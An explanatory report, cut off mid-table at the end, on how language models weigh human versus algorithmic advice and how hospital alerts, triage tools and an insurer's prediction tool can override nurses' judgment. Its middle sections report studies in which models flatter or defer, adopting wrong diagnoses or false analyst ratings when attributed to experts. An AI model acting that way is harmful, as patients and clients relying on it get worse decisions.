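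The models bet on the algorithm about 70 percent of the time when predicting student performance and whether an offender would reoffend. Their preference for the algorithm was smallest on heart disease, where 53 percent of bets went to the algorithm, 35 percent went to the cardiologist and the rest were undecided. In 35 of the 48 pairings of eight models with six tasks, the model was significantly more likely to pick the better predictor when it was the algorithm. The opposite was true in three pairings, and ten showed no clear difference. When the researchers described both predictors as algorithms, the models had no consistent preference, so the human label probably caused the difference.

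In January 2026 the team repeated everything with six models released in 2025: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout. The paper's regressions imply these chances of betting on the stronger predictor in a typical task:

| | Stronger predictor is the human | Stronger predictor is the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models, tested 2024 | 31% | 78% |
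| Larger models, tested 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller models, tested 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger models, tested 2026 | 96% | over 99% |

The smaller 2024 models bet on an algorithm that did no better than a coin flip over an expert who was right 90 percent of the time in more than two-thirds of cases. By 2026, models had almost stopped doing this. The remaining bias narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.06), and most of the change came from newer models getting better at reading the track records. The difference in accuracy was easy to see, though. Bo and colleagues didn't test a closer comparison, such as 80 versus 70 percent, which would leave more room for the label to matter.

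Stated trust moved in the opposite direction. The newer models' average ratings for humans and algorithms were close to equal, but all six rated the algorithm above the human more often than expected by chance. In 2024 the models gave people higher trust scores but bet against them, while in 2026 their trust scores favoured algorithms more than their bets did. These mismatches are much better evidence than the GPT-4 study's results that an agent's trust scores can misrepresent how it treats human advice.

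### Experts, friends and other models

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, found that language models were strongly swayed by answers attributed to people, provided that the people were experts. They tested Llama 3.3 70B, from late 2024, and Grok-3 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1, all from 2025. The models answered 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three sets, covering reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgment. A typical prompt added that nine domain experts had all answered "no". Other versions attributed the same answer to friends or to other language models. The attributed answer was correct in a random half of cases, so it carried no information about the right answer.

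When all nine respondents were wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer this often:

| | Nine experts | Nine other language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 37% | 16% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39% | 16% |
| Moral judgment | 64% | 39% |

The models got 10 to 12 percent of the reading questions wrong even without advice, so advice from other language models raised the error rate by only a few percentage points, and advice from experts raised it by about 25. Friends had about as much influence as other language models.

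In a second experiment, one human and one language model disagreed with each other. The tested models rarely changed their original answers. When the human was an expert, they did so on about 7 percent of the reading questions. When they did change, they moved to the expert's side 91 percent of the time on reading questions, 95 percent on reasoning questions and 81 percent on moral questions. When the human was a friend, most changes were to the other language model's side, and only 28 to 40 percent were to the friend's.

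The word "human" therefore does little for a piece of advice, whereas "expert" does a lot. That fits the GPT-4 study, whose human source had no title. It seems to clash with the bets, where the human was a cardiologist or another relevant expert and still lost. The designs differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | Feng and colleagues | Bo and colleagues | Bajaj and Tiganj |
|---|---|---|---|
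| Human source | Person with no title | Expert in the task | Expert or friend |
| Alternative | Machine learning model | Algorithm | Other language models |
| Track record | Last round's performance | Ten past cases | None |
| What the model does | Merges two numbers | Bets on one predictor | Answers yes or no |
| Result | Slight loss for the human | Strong tilt to the algorithm in 2024, mostly gone by 2026 | Strong pull towards experts only |

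The track record probably matters most. If a prompt contains nothing about past accuracy, the label "expert" is the only evidence of reliability, so it makes sense to give it some weight. Once the prompt includes ten scored predictions, the label adds almost no information, and a model that still prefers one label over the other is making an error. What the expert is compared with also matters. In a side test, Bo and colleagues found that stated trust in the machine dropped when they called it an "LLM agent" instead of an algorithm, and rose when they called it an "expert algorithm". Bajaj and Tiganj may have compared their experts with a less trusted alternative.

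The three results apply to different arrangements. A discount like GPT-4's matters little to an insurer whose agent averages an adjuster's figure with a software estimate. The betting result is a concern for a hospital whose agent chooses whether a physician or a specialised algorithm should assess a patient, especially if the hospital runs an old or small model to save money. If the agent reads a consultant's note before answering, the more likely problem is that it will defer to the consultant's mistake.

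None of the three experiments gives the human any information the agent lacks. The advice is just a number or a "yes", not backed by an observation such as grey skin or a bent frame. The experiments therefore measure only the effect of the label, not whether an agent would notice that a nurse knows something it doesn't.

### When the advice comes from a clinician

Medical studies come closer to that because some include the clinician's reasons. Most medical studies have no machine-labelled adviser for comparison, so they measure how much weight clinicians' advice gets, but not whether a machine's advice would get more.

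Models consistently give more weight to advice from people described as more expert. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 models in mathematics, law and medicine. As the endorser's stated expertise rose, the models followed wrong endorsements more readily and became more confident in the wrong answers. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models released between 2024 and 2026 on 1,035 diagnostic cases. After each model had made its diagnosis, the researchers suggested a wrong one, attributing it either to experienced clinicians or to medically untrained neighbours. Every model was less accurate when the suggestion was attributed to clinicians, by between 5 and 38 percentage points. Because the wording of the two messages differed slightly, the researchers also tested GPT-5 mini, a 2025 model, with messages that differed only in the source.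 Its accuracy was 65 percent when the suggestion was attributed to clinicians and 72 percent when it was attributed to neighbours.

AI agents do discount human advice when it comes from the bottom of the medical hierarchy. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave 308 multiple-choice cases to GPT-4o, from 2024, and to Qwen3.7-plus and Claude Sonnet 5, both from 2026. When GPT-4o disagreed with a medical student, it switched to the student's answer 2 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent when it disagreed with a specialist. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 4 and 14 percent.

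Correct answers from students lowered the accuracy of two of the models compared with getting no opinion, GPT-4o by 3.2 points and Claude Sonnet 5 by 4.2. These drops amount to only 10 to 13 cases, so they may partly be noise. An invented track record had a much larger effect. When the prompt stated that a physician had been wrong in all nine previous cases, that physician's correct answers cut GPT-4o's accuracy by 14 points. It is reasonable to avoid the answers of someone who is always wrong, but nobody had checked the record, and a hospital's data on who was right could easily be unreliable.

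An explanation helped GPT-4o correct its errors more than the adviser's expertise did. It corrected 58 percent of them when a medical student gave the right answer with a sound explanation, and 36 percent when a specialist gave the right answer alone. A triage nurse who types "grey, damp skin, on a beta blocker" may therefore get more weight than one who types only "level 2". In a separate test, however, a wrong answer with a plausible but fabricated explanation overturned 31 percent of GPT-4o's correct decisions, compared with 1 percent for a wrong answer alone.

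Zhu and colleagues also ran the one direct comparison between a clinician's label and an AI's. They took 92 cases that GPT-4o had got wrong and showed it two answers, its own earlier one and a physician's correct one. It chose the physician's answer in 29 to 31 percent of cases when the answers were labelled, depending on their order, and in 35 percent when they were not. The labels therefore reduced the number of times it chose the physician's answer by three to five cases out of 92. GPT-4o mostly kept its wrong answers even without labels, presumably because whatever caused the original mistakes was still present. When the physician challenged it directly, it corrected only 20 percent of its wrong answers.

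### Models that hold their ground

This kind of stubbornness may make models reject more useful human advice than any bias against the label does, and it varies greatly between models. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), an older test, found the reverse problem. It compared a language model with an ideal Bayesian observer, which updates its confidence exactly as far as the evidence warrants. The model's confidence shifted about 2.6 times as far as it should have after opposing advice, but roughly the right amount after supporting advice.

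*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models from 2024 and 2025 on 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Giving the models an expert's list of possible diagnoses raised the proportion of answers that included the right one by an average of 20 percentage points. Some of that gain came from copying, because the expert's list contained the right diagnosis. Lists that omitted it lowered the proportion by an average of 5 points, and by 30 for GPT-4o.

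A clinician then challenged the models' diagnoses, arguing for the right one when a model was wrong and for a plausible alternative when it was right.

| | Switched to the right diagnosis | Switched to the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 (2025), reasoning off | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 (2025), high reasoning | 26% | 6% |
| Qwen3-80B Thinking (2025) | 12% | 7% |

GPT-4o agreed with almost everyone, so its agreement is of little use as a second opinion. When an expert's diagnosis was correct, GPT-5 with high reasoning rejected it about three times in four, even though the diagnosis was already on its own list of possibilities. In a hospital, a physician could correctly name the disease and the system could keep recommending tests for another one.

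GPT-5 defers to the clinician less often with high reasoning, and whether that is worse depends on how often the clinician is right. If either the clinician or GPT-5 is right in every disagreement, and both settings start from the same diagnoses, the figures above imply that turning reasoning off gives more correct final diagnoses when the clinician is right in more than about 40 percent of disagreements. Below that, high reasoning is better. To choose a setting, a hospital would need to know how often its own physicians are right when they disagree with the model, and that rate could differ between a specialist and a first-year resident.

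### When the advice comes from an analyst

In the available finance experiments, models give human opinions too much weight. *Fin-Bias* (Hu and Zhao, 2026) used 8,868 analyst reports on companies, each opening with a rating of bullish, neutral or bearish. Hu and Zhao asked models from 2024 and 2025 for their own rating, with the analyst's rating left in, removed, or replaced by a false one that could contradict the rest of the report.

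GPT-5.1 agreed with the analyst in 87 percent of cases when it saw only the body of the report, and in 95 percent when it also saw the rating. When shown a false rating, it adopted it 34 percent of the time. It would have chosen the false rating by itself in at most 13 percent of cases, because that is how often it disagreed with the analyst when it saw no rating. GPT-4.1 adopted the false rating in 49 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 36 percent. The smaller open models ranged from 11 to 60 percent, with no clear relation to size.

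These three models gained nothing from following the analysts. Hu and Zhao scored each rating against the stock's later return, and the analysts were right 33 percent of the time. By that standard 40 percent of the stocks were neutral, so always answering "neutral" would have been more accurate. The analysts rated 72 percent of companies bullish and 0.3 percent bearish, as one would expect from people with commercial reasons to be optimistic. Removing the rating barely changed the three models' accuracy and, if anything, raised it slightly.

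Earnings forecasts show a similar pattern. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) tested how well models forecast companies' earnings per share with and without the analysts' consensus. Seeing the consensus raised the share of forecasts within the analysts' range from 41 to 60 percent, but it made the forecasts less accurate when compared with the earnings companies later reported. The models also beat the best individual analyst 7 percentage points less often.

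## What happens when an alert or a score outranks a nurse?

An AI agent gives a person's advice some weight each time it produces an answer. Most hospital software only displays an alert or a score, and the hospital's rules determine what a nurse who disagrees can do.

Two American nurses have publicly described disagreeing with a sepsis alert. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection and a major cause of death in US hospitals. Early treatment is critical, so hospitals often attach a protocol to the alert, which is a fixed list of steps to take immediately.

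### Two sepsis alerts

*Nurses vs. AI*, from Becker's Hospital Review, summarises an account that Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, California, gave the *Wall Street Journal*. An alert indicated that one of her patients had sepsis. Beebe was sure it was wrong because the algorithm wasn't taking the patient's leukemia into account. Her objection was reasonable, since leukemia can disturb the white blood cell count, which clinicians also use as a sign of infection.

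According to Beebe, hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol for any patient flagged for sepsis. She could override it only with a physician's approval, and she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the blood, and the test came back negative. The draw exposed the patient to a risk of infection and could add to his costs.

UC Davis described its rules differently. It told the *Journal* that drawing blood after a sepsis alert is recommended but not required, and that a nurse who feels strongly that the protocol makes no sense for a patient should use clinical judgment and contact the physician. It said nurses face no discipline for an override unless it is "blatantly against standards of care". Both accounts could be sincere, because a policy can allow overrides while the nurse on shift believes it doesn't, and the nurse's belief determines whether the patient's blood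 is drawn. The exception for blatant cases also weakens the hospital's assurance, because a nurse can't be sure how it would judge an override if the patient did have sepsis.

The second nurse, Adam Hart, works at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a shift a few years ago when he was helping in the emergency department. An elderly woman arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse, who runs the shift, told Hart to put her in a room, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids.

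Hart examined the woman and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Sepsis can make blood vessels widen and leak, which lowers blood pressure, and fluids help to refill them. Healthy kidneys later pass the surplus as urine, but a patient whose kidneys have failed needs a dialysis machine to remove it. A large volume of fluid can therefore back up into the patient's lungs and make it hard to breathe. Hart warned the charge nurse of this risk, but the nurse told him to give the fluids anyway because of the alert. He refused. A physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

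A hospital spokesperson told Scientific American that the hospital could not comment on a specific case, but that AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgment of its care teams.

The woman may well have had sepsis, and nothing in Hart's account shows that the alert was wrong. Hart objected to the standard treatment, which didn't suit a patient on dialysis. His objection comes close to one of Meehl's "broken leg" cases, because the catheter was easy to see and directly relevant to the decision. But nobody knows whether the fluids would have hurt her, since she never got them.

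### How an alert becomes an order

In both cases, the prediction had become an instruction by the time it reached the nurse. A sepsis model estimates how likely sepsis is, and its designers choose a threshold above which it raises an alert. The hospital's protocol then attaches actions to the alert, and a senior colleague or a rule requires the nurse to carry them out. An alert can be useful even if most of the patients it flags don't have sepsis, but a nurse who is told to start fluids can't tell whether the model's estimate was 15 percent or 90.

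The burden of proof also moves to whoever objects. Nurses can follow the protocol without giving a reason, but to refuse they need a good reason, a physician who agrees, and some willingness to take the blame. An alert that comes without an explanation is hard to argue against. "I can't know why. I just have to do it," Beebe told the *Journal*. Such a system gives the nurse's judgment almost no weight until a physician steps in, which happened in Hart's case because one was within earshot.

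A rule that makes nurses draw blood even when they think a sepsis alert is false is defensible, even if they are nearly always right. Suppose a nurse feels sure that 100 alerts are false, and is right about 95 of them. Overriding all 100 would spare 95 patients a blood test but delay treatment for five who have sepsis. Most people would accept the 95 needless tests to avoid those delays. Beebe's negative result is not evidence against such a rule, because most of the tests the rule requires would be negative.

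The argument is much weaker for Hart's patient, because a large volume of fluid is dangerous to someone with failing kidneys. A mistaken blood draw does little harm but the wrong fluids could kill a patient, so it makes little sense to give an alert the same authority over both.

The nurse's incentives also differ from the patient's. In the example, the nurse gets no reward for the 95 correct overrides but could be reprimanded for each of the five mistakes. A nurse who fears a reprimand will comply with all 100 alerts, and will probably comply even when the action is dangerous. Clinicians cited by Becker's Hospital Review warned that nurses who are punished for overrides will rely more on the software. Some nurses may do so without any threat. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses at Sparrow Hospital in Lansing, Michigan, has noticed that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations.

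Beebe and Hart were under pressure to do something unneeded or harmful, whereas Feng and colleagues warned about delayed treatment. Alerts could also delay treatment by taking up nurses' time. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false positives. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to check each one, which takes nurses away from patients they already know are at high risk. Kaiser replied that it rigorously tests and continuously monitors its tools, and that care teams make the decisions.

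If Mitchell's estimate of half is right, that is not a bad rate for a warning system. In the invented triage figures for 1,000 patients, slightly more than half of the urgent ratings were false alarms. The system might still be a poor use of nurses' time, depending on how many true alerts concern patients the nurses had not already noticed.

In 2023 UC Davis began testing another device, BioButton, on its bone marrow transplant unit. The chest sensor tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. Beebe found its alerts vague. Managers had told nurses that it could help detect bleeding in the brain early, but she pointed out that the first signs include slurred speech and trouble waking the patient, which it doesn't measure. The hospital stopped using it after about a year. Beebe says nurses identified the sickest patients much faster than the device did. The hospital says only that the alerts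 had no clear advantage over existing monitoring. Because the hospital's own trial supported the nurses' objection, this is better evidence than either sepsis story, though it concerns a sensor that failed to help, not an alert that overruled anyone.

The sepsis stories are good evidence that an alert can outrank a nurse with a sound objection, but they can't show how often this happens or does harm. To find out, a hospital would have to record every alert that a nurse disagreed with, what the nurse then did, and what turned out to be wrong with the patient. News stories are not a substitute for these records, because a nurse who objected to a correct alert has much less reason to call a reporter than one like Hart, whose objection a physician supported.

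The public record of Hart's case is also limited. *Incident 1374* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database's public catalogue of harms and near misses, relies only on the Scientific American article. It lists the software's developer as unknown and uses the article's publication date instead of the date of the event. An automatic classifier filed the case under lack of capability in the AI system, although the protocol may have been at fault.

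### The seizure at UMass Memorial

Hospital managers also tell stories about these tools, but theirs tend to favor the tool. UMass Memorial Medical Center in Massachusetts began a trial of the triage tool KATE in February 2023. KATE reads the intake form, the nurse's notes and any existing patient record, and suggests an Emergency Severity Index level. In TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage*, Ken Shanahan, the hospital's senior director of emergency medicine, recalls that in the first few weeks a nurse disagreed with KATE's assessment of how serious a patient's condition was. About 20 minutes later the patient had a seizure. Shanahan says the nurse concluded that KATE "must've been seeing something differently", and that the staff were "definitely sold at that point."

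This is weaker evidence than Hart's account because a manager is telling it on the nurse's behalf. It is also unclear whether the seizure was related to the data behind KATE's rating, or whether a more urgent level would have changed the patient's care within those 20 minutes. The account is still useful alongside Hart's, because nurses do miss things. A hospital that collected only stories like Hart's would conclude that it should listen to nurses more, or less if it collected only stories like Shanahan's.

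The rules at UMass Memorial were nearly the opposite of those Beebe described. Experienced nurses had worried about the tool's mistakes and their own liability. Managers met with the Massachusetts Nurses Association and the local union's bargaining committee, and assured them that nurses would have the final say and would not get into trouble for overriding KATE. The nurse in the story was free to override it, and nurses' judgment probably counted for less afterwards because they had become more willing to defer to the tool. One memorable case is a poor reason to defer more, and a comparison of many overrides with the patients' outcomes would be a better one.

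Shanahan also says that triage accuracy rose from around 55 percent to between 65 and 70 percent. That would be a large improvement, but how to interpret it depends on who decided which level was correct. If the hospital used KATE's own rating as the standard, the rise would show only that nurses agreed with KATE more often.

### What the unions' surveys found

The most direct figures on overrides come from National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union in the United States. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the union surveyed 1,042 registered nurses, and 24 percent said AI had prompted them to make choices about care or staffing that they believed were not in patients' best interest. The union asked those nurses, about 250 people, whether they could override the algorithm:

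| Could the nurse override? | Share of the 250 | Approximate share of all 1,042 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 17% | 4% |
| Only with a physician's or supervisor's permission | 34% | 8% |
| No | 31% | 7% |

About one respondent in six had therefore disagreed with an algorithm and either could not override it or needed permission. Other nurses thus report rules similar to those Beebe describes at her hospital, although UC Davis disputes her account. The figures don't show how often the nurses were right, because "not in the best interest of patients" was each nurse's own opinion.

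In a 2024 survey by the same union, 40 percent of nurses whose hospitals use automated predictions of patient outcomes said they could not change the scores to reflect their own judgment, as Advisory Board (2024) reported. A hospital has good reason to leave a model's score unchanged and record the nurse's disagreement separately, so that it can check later which was right. It matters more whether the nurse can act against the score, which the 40 percent figure doesn't show. In the same survey, 60 percent of nurses did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI.

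In a newer survey, 65 percent of nursing professionals said their behaviour was tracked (Diaz, 2026, *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched*). That could make overriding a recommendation feel riskier, since a nurse is more likely to fear discipline if a manager can easily see every override.

National Nurses United also campaigns on this subject. By March 2025 it had helped organise more than 20 demonstrations at hospitals, according to Euronews (2025), and union official Michelle Mahon said that hospitals want to "automate, de-skill and ultimately replace caregivers". Hospitals say that AI makes nurses more efficient and helps with burnout and understaffing. The union doesn't rule out useful AI, but Tech Policy Press' *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* describes it as much more outspoken than most American unions. The union is likely to hear more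 from nurses who share its worries, so its percentages are a poor guide to American nurses in general.

The union's proposal would reverse the burden of proof that Beebe and Hart faced. ASRN's *Nurses Don't Trust Employers To Safely Implement AI Tools* quotes the union's statement of principles, which would require developers and the hospitals that use a tool to show that it is safe. That would help with a badly tested sepsis model, but it would have helped Hart less, because a model can pass every accuracy test and still trigger a treatment that is wrong for a particular patient.

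In November 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, published a longer study, *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026). It lists the AI tools a nurse meets in a typical day, leaving out older scores that add up points by fixed rules. Wells and Park drew the list from focus groups with nurses and a review of industry and news sources, then refined it with feedback from a workshop. They examined three tools closely, for scheduling, patient monitoring and charting. They argue that the rapid and haphazard introduction of AI is reorganising nurses' work, with significant risks for workers and patients. They also say hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without guidance on who is responsible when a tool makes an error.

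The report opens with Susan, a fictional nurse based on real nurses' experiences, who has spent a week looking for someone on staff who can override the scheduling software. The real complaints are about a program called Timpani. The Chinese news service 格隆汇 (Gelonghui) reports in *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026) that unionised nurses described six shifts in a row, ignored requests for leave, and one intensive care shift that the software left badly short of staff. That shortage could endanger several patients at once, although no alert or triage score is involved.

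Focus groups can show what kinds of problems exist, but not how common each one is. The AI Now Institute's *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio* calls the research "action-oriented" and includes worker dignity among its concerns, so the institute doesn't present the work as neutral either.

These sources are also not independent of one another. For their claim about the lack of guidance, Wells and Park cite the union's 2024 survey and the Scientific American article that contains Hart's story. That article also features Beebe, who represents the California Nurses Association at UC Davis.

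### nH Predict and the 1 percent target

A score can also outrank a nurse in an insurance office. naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, manages care after a hospital stay for private Medicare plans, which mostly cover older Americans. Its tool nH Predict compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates, among other things, how many days the patient will spend in a skilled nursing facility. About 2,000 care coordinators, licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, work with the patients and facilities.

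In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, Potter (2026), a prominent critic of health insurers, recounts the health news outlet STAT's reporting on naviHealth's internal documents. According to this account, the company set a target for 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1 percent of the days nH Predict projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline.

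One percent of a 19-day stay is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, coordinators would have had almost no room to use their own judgment. If it applied to an average over many patients, a coordinator could have allowed one patient three extra days, but would have had to make up for them with shorter stays for others. Either way, the target would have pushed coordinators towards less care, whereas the sepsis protocols pushed nurses towards more.

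UnitedHealth Group denies that the tool, nH Predict, makes coverage decisions. In its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company says that coordinators may approve coverage, but only medical directors, a group of about 122 physicians, may deny it. Doubtful cases go to one of these directors, who applies Medicare's criteria and does not rely on nH Predict. Coordinators use the tool to plan a patient's discharge and to help choose when to review whether the patient still needs to stay.

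Those review dates could matter a lot even if this description is entirely true. A physician can deny further coverage only when a case comes up for review, so an estimate that brings the review forward could shorten a stay even if no physician ever sees the estimate. UnitedHealth says coordinators set the schedule by their own clinical judgment, but that is a weaker safeguard if they had to stay within 1 percent of the estimate.

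The families of patients sued in November 2023. The first named patient, Gene Lokken, was a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and the family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) accepts that medical records show the fractures, that appeals were filed on Lokken's behalf, and that the company did not cover the services he received after the denial. It denies that the company used the tool wrongly.

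The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate also comes from the suit. The plaintiffs allege that about 90 percent of appeals against denials succeeded, but that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. If 0.2 percent of 100,000 denials were appealed, there would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Potter also reports that more than 80 percent of appeals succeeded across all private Medicare plans in 2023, so a high reversal rate is not unique to nH Predict.

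No court has yet decided whether the nH Predict tool replaced physicians. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let two contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the remaining question is whether the company complied. The plaintiffs argue in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that members paid premiums for this review process and got nH Predict instead.

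The most useful ruling so far is the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). Issued in March by Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins, it requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also produce records since November 2017 on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors, which could confirm or refute the reported 1 percent target. Elkins ruled only that these documents are relevant and left open whether the tool makes coverage decisions.

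The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and its tool, nH Predict, in 2019. Congressional staff, not a court, made that finding. Because UnitedHealthcare began using both at the same time, the finding can't show which of them caused the rise.

Even if physicians did make every denial, that alone wouldn't show how much their judgment counted. Potter describes a separate suit against the insurer Cigna, which alleges that its doctors denied claims in batches at a rate of about one a second. A doctor working at that speed would sign every decision without judging any of the claims. The allegation concerns a different company and a different system, but in either case, counting signatures wouldn't show whether the doctors had used their judgment.

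As of September 2026 the court had not certified the case as a class action. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request certification and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. Both dates may slip, because on 1 September Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to add a new defence, gave the plaintiffs' experts another month, and asked both sides to propose extensions to the other deadlines (*Minute Entry*, 2026).

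## Does heavier reliance on AI delay urgent care?

Relying heavily on an AI tool can delay urgent care in two ways. A false alarm takes staff away from other patients, as Elven Mitchell complained in Modesto. A low score can also wrongly reassure staff who were right to worry, delaying treatment for a patient who needs it now. But heavy reliance can also speed up care, because models catch some patients whom nurses miss, as Mount Sinai's admission model did.

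False alarms are fairly easy to count, because each one leaves an alert and a negative test in the record. False reassurance leaves very little evidence, since a nurse who feels uneasy about a patient but moves on after seeing a low score has no reason to write this down. Adam Hart could refuse to give fluids because the alert came with an order, but a low score doesn't come with an order that a nurse could refuse.

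AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), an article by three Ohio State University researchers, describes a hypothetical nurse working the night shift on an understaffed surgical ward where most alarms are false. A dashboard labels one patient "low risk", so the nurse goes to see others. Minutes later, that patient's oxygen drops dangerously. The algorithm had missed a slow rise in heart rate over several hours. The false alarms probably make false reassurance worse here, because a nurse who has answered alarms all night will welcome a reason to skip one.

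A low score can delay care even when hospital rules let nurses act on their own judgment. *Dynamic early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration in patients with respiratory disease* describes a hospital where nurses can ask for a medical review even when the patient's score is below the alert threshold. Under such a rule, a low score delays care only if the nurse defers to it and doesn't ask for a review.

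### The Ohio State experiment

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, who wrote the AI Frontiers article, tested how readily people yield. As Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) explains, they recruited 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses for a remote monitoring task. Each participant reviewed 10 past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Every case came with a display of the patient's demographics, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers varied what the AI added to it:

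- nothing
- a percentage prediction that the patient would need emergency care
- annotations marking the data relevant to the patient's condition
- both the prediction and the annotations

Participants performed well if they were very concerned about the emergency patients and not very concerned about the others. Compared with working without AI, they performed 53 to 67 percent better when the predictions were most correct and 96 to 120 percent worse when the predictions were most misleading.

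The percentages measure the change in how well participants' concern ratings separated emergencies from non-emergencies, relative to their ratings without AI. Suppose that without AI they rated emergencies 7 on average and non-emergencies 3, a gap of 4 points. A 60 percent improvement would widen the gap to 6.4 points. A 100 percent decline would close it, so the ratings would no longer distinguish the two groups. A 120 percent decline would bring the gap to −0.8, meaning that participants worried more about non-emergencies than emergencies. These changes in ratings don't translate directly into missed emergencies, minutes of delay or deaths.

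The losses were larger than the gains, but that alone doesn't make the tool harmful on average. The midpoints of the two ranges are a gain of 60 percent and a loss of 108 percent. With those values, and assuming every prediction falls at one extreme or the other, the tool would improve the average rating unless more than about 36 percent of its predictions were misleading. A hospital that looked only at the average might buy it. But in an average, slightly better ratings of several easy patients can offset one emergency that nobody responds to, and few hospitals would accept that trade if asked directly.

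Adding explanatory annotations to a prediction made no significant difference, even when the annotated data didn't support the prediction. Annotations alone had an effect similar to that of predictions, but weaker. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away". A less prominent display might have done less damage, so the result is stronger evidence against this design than against explanations in general. It is still a warning for hospitals that rely on an explanation beside the score to help nurses catch its mistakes.

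The most worrying result concerns cases that the algorithm struggled with but participants handled well by themselves. These cases should have been a good basis for complementarity, and under Donahue and colleagues' condition, the person's judgment should get more weight in them. Instead, when participants saw a misleading prediction, they gave up their own judgment and got these cases wrong too. According to AI Frontiers, follow-up analyses suggest that participants couldn't reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones, and that lack of effort was not the cause.

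The AI Frontiers article calls the participants "nurses" throughout, although only twelve, fewer than 3 percent, were licensed. Most were undergraduates with varying amounts of clinical training. The researchers accounted for differences in clinical experience and argue that years of experience don't reliably predict who will recover from an AI's mistakes, but the study included too few licensed nurses to settle that.

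Qualified staff seem to have the same problem, though perhaps to a lesser degree. Tajima's *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* summarises an experiment by Kücking and colleagues in which 223 physicians and nurses looked for maceration (skin softened by moisture) around wounds. Correct AI advice multiplied the odds of a correct decision by ten, which would raise someone's accuracy from 50 percent to 91 percent. Wrong advice significantly reduced accuracy, but people with longer work experience were less likely to follow it, so experienced nurses might have done better than Ohio State's students.

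Another limit is that the participants never saw a patient. They had only the information on the screen, so they could not notice signs missing from the algorithm's data, such as grey, damp skin. The experiment shows that a prediction can change how people interpret data they share with the algorithm. A nurse with evidence from the bedside might resist a bad prediction more firmly, or might not have time to think about it.

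Morey, Rayo and Woods have been developing a method called joint activity testing since 2020, mostly in projects with 20 to 30 participants. They test people and software together on a range of difficult cases, including ones where the software does well, poorly and somewhere in between, and report the results for each kind separately. This costs more and takes longer than running an algorithm on stored data. The researchers also choose the cases, so a hospital can't use the results to estimate how often misleading predictions will occur and needs its own records for that.

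### A triage aid before and after

Researchers have also measured how patients' time in hospital changed after emergency departments adopted a tool. The triage aid that Levin and colleagues describe was introduced at three departments at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. The original study of the rollout, published in NEJM AI in 2025, compared the 180 days before with the 180 days after. It also compared nurses who often agreed with the aid to those who rarely did.

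These figures for the two periods come from Levin and colleagues' economic evaluation. The first and last rows were calculated by subtraction from its counts, and the first row assumes that every patient received a triage level.

| | 180 days before | 180 days after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at level 1 or 2 | 27% | 25% |
| Patients at level 3 | 49% | 40% |
| Patients at level 4 or 5 | 24% | 35% |
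| Median time in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |
| Left before a decision on their care | 2.3% | 2.2% |

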